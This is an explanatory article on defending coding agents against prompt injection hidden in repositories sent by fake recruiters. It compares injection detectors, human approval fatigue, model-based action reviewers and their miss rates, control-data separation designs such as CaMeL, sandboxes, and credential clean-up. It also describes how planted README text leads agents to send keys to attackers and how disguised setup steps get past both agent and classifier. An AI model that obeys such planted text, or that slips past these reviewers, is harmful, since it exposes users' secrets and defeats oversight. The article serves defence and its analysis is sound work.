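False alarms can make an agent useless. At their default settings, the detectors flagged anywhere from none to more than 90 percent of harmless tool outputs. One version of ProtectAI's detector flagged 30.1 percent of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo, which would have stopped 69.1 percent of the tasks because a task often needs several outputs. PIGuard classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with full confidence. Liu left two more detectors out of the comparison because they flagged every harmless README passage.

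The best detector, from Horizon-Labs, had almost no false alarms and caught 82.2 percent of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, but only 37.7 percent of those in BIPIA. Neither of the agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, involves a software repository. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper limits. Maloyan and Namiot cite tests in which attackers adapted to six detectors and got past them 78 to 93 percent of the time. The bypass rates previously reported for the same detectors were all below 12 percent.

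Instruction files are especially hard to screen because even a harmless AGENTS.md consists of instructions to an agent. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 100 clean files from public repositories and 100 copies with planted text. ProtectAI's detector missed every poisoned file. PromptArmor, which uses a large model to judge each file, missed 20 percent but flagged 34 percent of the clean files. PIShield had the best balance, missing 21 percent and wrongly flagging 11 percent. All the planted text came from one attack method, so the detectors might do better or worse against others.

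Even at PIShield's error rates, most warnings would be false alarms in practice. If 20 of 1,000 instruction files were poisoned, PIShield would catch about 16 of them and also flag about 108 clean ones, so only about one warning in eight would be real. A developer might accept that for a coding test from an unknown recruiter, where poisoned files are presumably more common, but would soon turn the detector off for everyday work. False alarms do less harm in Claude Code because it adds a warning for the model instead of withholding the text.

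### Approval of each command by a person

Unlike a detector, a candidate who approves commands knows what they asked for and that the project came from a stranger on LinkedIn. But according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), they have to judge both what a command will do and whether it belongs to the task they delegated, and the approval prompt often doesn't help with either. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show the raw command on a single line, which gives users less information than a plan or a comparison of file versions.

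*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for instance naming a routine setup script without showing what the script would do.

The largest published test of how well people catch dangerous commands appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue.

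The testers were working on someone else's project in an environment built for the study, so they had little to lose by clicking yes. People guarding their own passwords may be more careful. But the command was clearly dangerous, and more testers would probably have approved a malicious step that resembled normal setup. The decline during a session is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, since the setting stayed the same throughout.

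Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of plans. The higher rejection rate suggests that users read the plans, though not necessarily that they check them for safety, because people reject plans for many reasons, including taste. Users might therefore give each decision more attention if they were asked to make fewer, larger ones, but a plan that includes "run the project's setup script" still leaves them unsure what the script does.

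Experienced users seem to have moved in that direction already. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that they both turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent more often than other users. Watching the work as a whole may be a better use of their attention, but an interruption comes too late if a single command has already sent a key to an attacker.

### Approval by a second model

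Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review have a model make most approval decisions. Fatigue doesn't affect the model, and in Anthropic's experiment it blocked 89 percent of the commands shown to the testers. It blocked 800 commands that people had approved and allowed six that people had blocked.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers of defense. A probe scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an injection. A classifier then judges the agent's proposed actions, except edits inside the project and actions on a safe list. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool outputs or the agent's explanations. Text in a README therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a deceived agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If the agent tries to send a file of keys to an outside server, the classifier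 can reject the action without information about what prompted it.

The same choice makes it hard for the classifier to judge a plausible setup step, because it doesn't receive the README that recommended a script, or the script's text if the agent has only read it from the project. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem, that the classifier sometimes can't tell where the agent got a detail the user never mentioned.

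Some of the defaults also suit a developer's own project better than a stranger's. The classifier trusts the repository the user is working in, and an exception to its blocking rules lets the agent install packages already listed in the project's manifest. In a recruiter's project, the recruiter wrote that list. Another rule blocks code cloned from outside repositories, but it is unclear from Anthropic's description how the classifier applies this rule when the user has chosen such a repository as the working folder.

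Anthropic tuned the classifier to interrupt rarely. A fast first stage blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and a slower second stage, which reasons about the flagged actions, cut this to 0.4 percent. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions getting through from 6.6 to 17 percent. The 17 percent figure is based on only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The complete system missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked it for two weeks, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

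Codex combines its reviewer with a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and got no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times. In an artificial test, the reviewer denied 99.3 percent of injected attempts to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI added attempts to delete or alter data, the rate was 90.2 percent, mostly because the reviewer rated the attempts it allowed as too minor to block.

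OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the reviewer evaluates an action only when the agent asks to cross a boundary. A planted instruction could get the agent to weaken the web shop's login code with an edit made entirely inside the project folder, where neither product's reviewer would normally look at it. The candidate would have to find the edit by reading the changes.

Anthropic commissioned the most direct comparison of the two products from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83 percent of attacks succeeded under auto-review and 19.03 percent with full access.

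These results favour automatic review, but they are weaker evidence about the reviewers than the headline figures suggest. With auto mode's safeguards off, only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models, so the models resisted nearly all of them without a reviewer. The drop in Codex is larger, but auto-review also keeps the sandbox on, and the test can't separate the two effects. Ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent attacks. If each scenario counts once, no successful attacks in 72 scenarios is still compatible with a weakness to about 4 percent of such scenarios. The tests also used a browser connection instead of repository files, and the attacks were optimised against an older Claude model. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published.

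Outside researchers and OpenAI's own testers have both got harmful commands past these reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues say they don't expect such a system ever to give firm guarantees. Anthropic likewise advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

In all the defences so far, the same model reads the README and decides what to do next. The alternative is to separate those jobs. Willison proposed using one model to plan and act and another to handle untrusted text. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues developed this pattern into a system called CaMeL, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published a collection of related design patterns. They all follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with consequences.

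In CaMeL, as described in its extension *CaMeLoT* (2026), a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out every step. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When a step needs information from an untrusted document, a quarantined model with no tools extracts it and the interpreter stores the answer as a value, so the planning model never reads the document.

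An injection can still make the quarantined model return a false value, such as an attacker's address in place of a colleague's. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against written policies, such as one that forbids sending a private file to an address found in an untrusted document. These checks are ordinary code, so instructions in the document can't override them.

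The guarantee limits what the agent can do. Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL solved 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security. Those tasks concern banking, travel, office work and messaging, where a planner can often set out the steps in advance. Programming is less predictable because an agent fixing a bug has to choose its next command based on the error message it reads.

Several 2026 projects try to widen the range of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the separation to groups of agents that pass work to one another. *Flowsh* (2026) tracks information flow in the shell, where coding agents run their commands. *CARI* (2026) lists related systems, including FIDES, which attaches security labels to an agent's data, and Progent, which lets developers program each tool's privileges.

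*Twin Agent* (2026) applies the idea to a coding agent that repairs bugs reported by strangers. An exploring agent reads the bug report and the code and can pass a hint to a second agent, but its commands don't run. Only the second agent can change the code, and it never reads the report. This suits a maintainer who trusts the repository but not the report. It helps a job candidate much less, because the second agent reads the repository, and both agents receive the output of any command the second agent runs.

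### Installing the web shop under such a design

Suppose the candidate asks such an agent to install the recruiter's web shop and start it. The planning model has not read the README, so it bases its plan on how JavaScript projects are usually installed. The plan is to find the required version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, then install the packages, start the shop and report its local address. The quarantined model reads the README only to fill gaps in that plan.

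| Item | Source | What the agent may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Install the project in this folder and start it | User | Turn it into a fixed list of steps |
| The command that installs packages | Planner, from the user's request | Run it once, with the project's install scripts off |
| The version of Node | README | Use it only as a version number, from a list of supported versions |
| The port on which the shop runs | README | Use it only as a whole number in the permitted range |
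| A one-time setup script | README | Leave it unrun and show it to the user as the README's suggestion |
| A request to send a settings file to a web address | README | Nothing, since no step in the plan sends files |

Planted text that completely fools the quarantined model may make the agent use the wrong port or an unsuitable version of Node, but it can't add a step to the plan. Even if the setup script is harmless, the shop won't start until the candidate approves running it. That approval prompt is more informative than an ordinary one because it shows that the command comes from a stranger's document rather than the candidate's request. The candidate could still approve it too quickly.

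The user can undo much of this protection by asking the agent to follow the README. The planner might then write a program that passes each command in the README to the shell. A good policy would require the user's approval for every such command, which brings back the fatigue that automatic review was meant to avoid.

The design also controls only who chooses the agent's steps. If the shop's own code is malicious, running it infects the machine even though the agent has obeyed only its user.

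### AI Now's argument

The AI Now Institute concludes from Friendly Fire that this kind of risk has no technical fix at the model level. In its view, the way models are built prevents them from reliably separating instructions from data. Automatic reviewers are also models, and they look for command patterns that an attacker can vary endlessly. Human review is unreliable too, since people tire of prompts and tend to accept what a machine proposes. The institute advises against giving untrusted data to any agent that can execute arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems.

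It addresses this advice mainly to organisations with safety-critical operations, where one successful attack could be a disaster. It also acknowledges that the obvious compromise, having a person approve every action, is unattractive because it removes most of the automation that made the agent useful.

The premise about models is well supported. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that its model or reviewer can guarantee the separation, and Anthropic's testers confirmed that people are poor at catching dangerous commands. But the conclusion also depends on how often the defences fail and how much damage a failure does. AI Now showed that an attack can succeed but did not measure how often, while the vendors have measured large improvements. A rare failure may be acceptable for a developer whose machine holds little of value, but it may not be for someone who holds the keys to a payment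 system.

The models that check an agent's commands don't necessarily fail on the same attacks as the agent. Anthropic's classifier never receives the text that misled the agent. If an agent follows 10 percent of planted instructions and the classifier independently misses 10 percent of the resulting commands, 1 percent of attacks succeed. If the same attacks fool both, 10 percent succeed. Crude attacks are probably closer to the first case, since a command that uploads a password file looks wrong whatever led to it. A disguised setup step is closer to the second, because the agent and the classifier both accept it when it fits what the user asked for. Friendly Fire, an attack of this kind, got past both the agent and the classifier.

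Designs that separate control from data are the strongest objection to the claim that the problem is insoluble. CaMeL's policy checks are not models, so AI Now's point about checkers doesn't apply to them. These designs also come close to following AI Now's advice, since the model that reads the untrusted text can't execute anything. The objection doesn't extend to the products AI Now tested, in which one model still both reads untrusted text and executes actions.

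Taken literally, the advice would also rule out most everyday use of coding agents, because nearly every project includes packages written by strangers, and an agent has to read their documentation and error messages. A developer who stopped using the agent would still encounter the same READMEs and install scripts, and the human reviewers in the study by Kao and colleagues missed the planted instructions too.

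Partial defences are worth having. If they stop nine attacks in ten, a fake recruiter gets a tenth as many victims. They become harmful when people trust them enough to take risks they would otherwise avoid, such as auditing a suspicious project on a work computer because auto mode is on. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends pairing every screening measure with a limit on what the agent can do, and warns against relying on the model's training or its prompt alone.

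AI Now's rule is sound for a coding test from an unknown recruiter, and it is not very burdensome. The candidate can still have an agent inspect the code, as long as the agent is limited to reading and searching files, as Imankulov's was.

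## Limiting what an opened project can reach

Trust prompts, model training and command approval sometimes fail to keep a stranger's project from doing harm. Isolation limits the files, servers and secrets within reach even if the project's code runs or the agent follows instructions in the project's text.

To steal a password, a program has to read it and then send it somewhere, so blocking either step prevents the theft. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* nevertheless recommends isolating both files and the network, because a program that can alter system files may be able to restore its network access. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* says it is just as necessary to prevent an agent from changing settings files, since the commands in them often run outside the sandbox.

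### Why ordinary user rights are enough

In *How to compromise your system with a job interview*, the blogger theaitch (2026) analysed a coding test that a friend had received through LinkedIn. Starting the application also started malware, which searched the user's home folder for SSH keys (used to log in to servers), cloud credentials, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware never asked for an administrator password because any program a user starts can normally read that user's files.

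The developer will therefore get no administrator prompt as a warning, and security software may not react either. Muncaster reports that the malware in the Binance attack got past the protection on the engineer's work computer. It helps to open the project somewhere else, where the same search will find nothing worth stealing.

### Sandbox, container, virtual machine or rented server

An agent's built-in sandbox uses the operating system to restrict the commands that the model requests. Codex's sandbox is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its standard settings give commands no network access and let them write only in the project and in temporary folders. The project's .git folder and its Codex settings stay read-only. Claude Code users have to switch the sandbox on. According to Anthropic's May 2026 documentation, sandboxed commands could by default write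 only in the project but could read almost the whole computer. If the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code displayed a warning and ran the commands without it. Users can change both the default read access and what happens when the sandbox can't start.

Claude Code's sandbox also limits which internet domains a command can contact, but approving a broad one such as github.com lets a command send stolen data there, much as the Miasma worm did. The sandbox also covers only commands, which is a larger gap. Hooks and MCP servers run directly on the user's machine, as Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains, so a project can use them to start a program outside the sandbox. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, still a research preview, confines the whole agent.

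A container holds a complete development environment, and hooks and MCP servers run inside it if the agent does. However, the container shares the main machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, and NVIDIA warns that code inside could attack the kernel directly. A more ordinary problem is that developers' tools give containers access to credentials for convenience. Microsoft's *Sharing Git credentials with your container* explains that VS Code's container extension reuses the developer's saved Git logins and lets the container use the program that holds their SSH keys. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container with full access, a malicious project can take anything in the container, including the Codex login. It recommends this setup only for trusted repositories, which rules out a test from an unknown recruiter. A project can also include its own container definition, so the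 candidate should use a different one.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes an escape to the main machine much harder. Most of the remaining exposure comes from what it shares with that machine. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes several such openings in the company's small virtual machines for agents:

- The usual start command shares the current project folder and lets the agent change it. A program inside can leave behind a Git hook or editor task that runs later, when the user works in the same folder on the main machine.
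- By default, programs inside can use the user's SSH keys to log in to servers or sign data, although the keys themselves stay outside.
- Programs inside can place text on the main machine's clipboard, so Docker advises users to check it before pasting.

Users can avoid the first two by creating the machine without a shared folder and turning off access to the keys.

A rented throwaway server starts with none of the user's files and is not on their home or office network, but the connection to it can undo that separation. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code Remote* warns that a compromised server could use the editor's remote connection to run code on the user's own computer. A plain terminal connection that doesn't share the user's SSH keys exposes much less.

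Hosted agent sessions are a ready-made alternative. Anthropic runs its sessions in virtual machines and keeps the user's GitHub token outside them. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts. But setup is also when the environment installs packages and has network access. The candidate should not add any secrets, because a stranger's install script could probably read them.

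Researchers have found flaws in sandboxes and vendors have patched them, so isolation software needs regular updates.

Some malware also behaves differently in isolation. Microsoft found that one family used in fake interviews can check whether it is running in a virtual machine. Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware via Code* describes another family that avoids cloud sandboxes and automated build systems. An uneventful run in a virtual machine is therefore poor evidence that a project is safe to open on the main computer.

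### Why secrets matter more than the machine

A stolen credential may work from any computer until it expires or someone cancels it, even after the employer replaces the infected laptop. Binance changed all of a wallet engineer's related credentials after the June infection, but in October the attackers stole credentials from the same engineer and used them from a colleague's computer.

Credentials for the automated pipelines that build and deploy software are easy to overlook in a clean-up. They often belong to an account that no person signs in to, so changing the developer's password does not disable them, and neither does wiping the laptop. The long-lived key in Mitiga's report was this kind of credential. An attacker may still be using such a key months later unless someone identifies and revokes the keys that were on the machine.

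Microsoft advises employers to issue short-lived credentials when people need them and to keep secrets in a vault instead of in files on developers' computers. A thief can use a stolen one-hour token for at most an hour, but can use a stolen one-year key for six months on average, if the theft is equally likely on any day. However, malware still on the computer can steal each new token. At Binance, the attackers reached the wallet engineers' computers nine days before the theft, so short-lived tokens alone might not have stopped them.

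Separate accounts reduce what an attacker can reach from one infected computer. An engineer can write code under an account that can't deploy it, and deploy from another account on another machine. This is less convenient, and it fails if the engineer keeps both logins on the same laptop.

A hardware key is a small device that uses a secret without releasing it, so malware can't copy the secret. Malware may still be able to request a login or signature while the key is plugged in, so a key that requires a touch for each use is safer. Hardware keys don't protect browser sessions that are already open.

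Many organisations lack even the simpler protections. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists plain-text secrets and missing network limits among four failures that the company's testers repeatedly found in AI agents over six months.

### What Microsoft and Trend Micro advise

Trend Micro calls a disposable environment the most effective way to prevent the first infection, and Microsoft also recommends one. The table lists their main measures, along with drawbacks and limits that are mostly inferred from how each measure works.

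| For | Measure | Step it breaks | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Do the test in a disposable virtual machine | Finding secrets after the code runs | Setup time; fails if the candidate signs in to personal accounts there |
| Candidates and employers | Review the project before installing or trusting it | Starting the malware | Takes time and skill; a reviewer can miss one line |
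| Employers | Provide isolated machines for interviews | Reaching company systems from a work computer | Staff who are secretly job-hunting won't ask for one |
| Employers | Restrict which programs can run, and from which folders | Starting the malware | Developers need many of the same programs every day |
| Employers | Use short-lived credentials and vaults | Using stolen secrets later | More frequent sign-ins; existing tools may need changes |
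| Employers | Monitor developers' computers for suspicious connections | Fetching more malware and uploading data | False alarms, especially at cryptocurrency companies |
| Repository owners | Require signed commits | Passing off a change as the victim's work | Every contributor has to manage a signing key |
| Repository owners | Block force pushes, which replace existing history | Hiding a change in old work | Contributors can't tidy up history they have already shared |
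| Repository owners | Require pull requests and review settings files closely | Getting the change into the project | Reviewers' time; difficult for a lone maintainer |
| Repository owners | Keep VS Code's settings folder out of Git | Spreading malicious tasks by accident | Teams lose shared editor settings |

Trend Micro says that signed commits and blocked force pushes "directly neutralize" the tool that rewrites victims' Git history. Blocking force pushes should work, because the tool depends on them. Signed commits help only if the attacker can't use the victim's signing key, and this attacker already controls the victim's computer. The key is therefore safest on a hardware device that requires a touch to sign.

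Trend Micro also overstates the benefit of leaving VS Code's settings folder out of Git when it says this stops the accidental spread entirely. Git's ignore list affects only files that Git isn't already tracking, so a malicious task file already committed to a recruiter's repository stays there. The list also has to include the settings folders of other editors and agents.

Repository owners shouldn't rely on automated scans in their build pipelines, because the malware Trend Micro studied avoids running there. If they find known traces of the campaign in a repository, Trend Micro advises them to assume that a developer's computer is infected, isolate it, revoke its credentials and warn everyone who uses the code.

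Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that employers should expect staff to interview on company time and should restrict what work laptops can download and run. He conceded that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without getting in the way of work. Employers could also promise not to punish anyone who reports a malicious test. This takes little effort, and an early report may let the company cancel credentials before the attackers use them.

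### What fair employers can change

Honest employers have made it normal to ask candidates to run unfamiliar code on their own computers, and fake recruiters take advantage of this. Employers can instead offer a hosted test, where the candidate works in a browser and the code runs on a separate server. If enough employers did this, a request to run a project locally would become a warning sign. But employers have to pay for the service, and candidates lose their usual tools, which may put some at a disadvantage.

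Hosted tests can be fake too. Microsoft describes interview websites that imitate real platforms and display an invented technical error, with instructions to fix it by pasting in a command that installs malware. An employer that uses hosted tests should publish the platform's address on its own website and state that candidates will never have to run a command on their own computers.

Employers can also make simpler changes, such as limiting a code review exercise to a few files that candidates read in a browser and comment on in writing, or publishing an address where candidates can check whether a recruiter is genuine. The company named in the test that theaitch analysed did not know about it and later posted a public warning.

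### A suspicious test arrives today

A developer who receives a coding test from a recruiter on LinkedIn should first look up the company without using the recruiter's links, and ask it whether the recruiter works there and sent the test. In the case theaitch describes, the warning signs included a Gmail address, a recruiter who was not listed with the company on LinkedIn, and a coding test before any introductory call. Microsoft also warns about newly created accounts or repositories, shortened links, and instructions to turn off security software.

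Any of these signs may have an innocent explanation, and finding none of them proves little. The Binance engineer's first interviewer shared a social media account with personal photos and videos, and attackers who invent a company can also vouch for its recruiter. The candidate should stop if the company denies knowing the recruiter, and should open the project somewhere with nothing to steal even if the company confirms the test.

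The candidate can open the project on a rented server or in a virtual machine without shared folders. They connect through a plain terminal, keep SSH keys where the project can't access them, and don't use that machine to sign in to email, a password manager or a personal GitHub account. If the project is private, a temporary token that can read only that repository is enough to clone it.

The candidate can take a first look with a read-only agent, but should still run it on the throwaway machine, because project settings could start a program when the agent opens the folder. If anything looks suspicious, the candidate should delete the machine and decline the test.

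If the agent finds nothing and the candidate wants to continue, it can edit the project and run commands on that machine. Its network access should cover only the package registry and its model provider. The shop may try to connect to other addresses, and the candidate can approve each one separately after checking what it is for. NVIDIA advises against saving these approvals because an attacker could exploit one later.

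The agent also needs credentials for its model, and a malicious project could steal them. A separate API key with a low spending limit reduces the loss, and the candidate can cancel it afterwards. Docker's virtual machines can avoid this risk by adding the key to requests outside the machine. When the work is finished, the candidate sends back only the changed files as text and deletes the machine, without copying the project to the main computer.

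The candidate may have read this advice too late. Reading the code on the hosting site should not have started anything. But a candidate who installed the packages, ran the shop, trusted the folder or started an agent there on the main computer should assume that malware ran, even if everything looks normal. The following order limits further losses:

1. Disconnect the computer from the network. If it belongs to an employer or held any work credentials, tell the employer's security team immediately and let them examine it before anyone wipes it.
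2. Use a different, clean device to move any cryptocurrency to a new wallet with a new secret phrase. Then cancel cloud keys, pipeline tokens, API keys and SSH keys, change passwords starting with email and the password manager, and sign out of all open sessions.
3. Check code repositories, pipelines and cloud accounts for changes or logins that nobody recognises, and warn collaborators about any altered code.
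4. Erase the computer and reinstall the operating system. Restore personal documents, but download programs again and get projects from copies that someone has checked.

The clean device matters because the malware that theaitch analysed re-uploaded browser data about once a minute and watched the clipboard, so it could have captured new passwords as well as old ones. Deleting the recruiter's folder would not be enough. Trend Micro found malware that inserted itself into VS Code, Cursor, Discord and GitHub Desktop, so it could start again after the original project was deleted.

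The candidate should also report the repository to its host and the recruiter's profile to LinkedIn, but should not expect them to be removed quickly. Imankulov reported both, and the malicious code was still online when he published his write-up.
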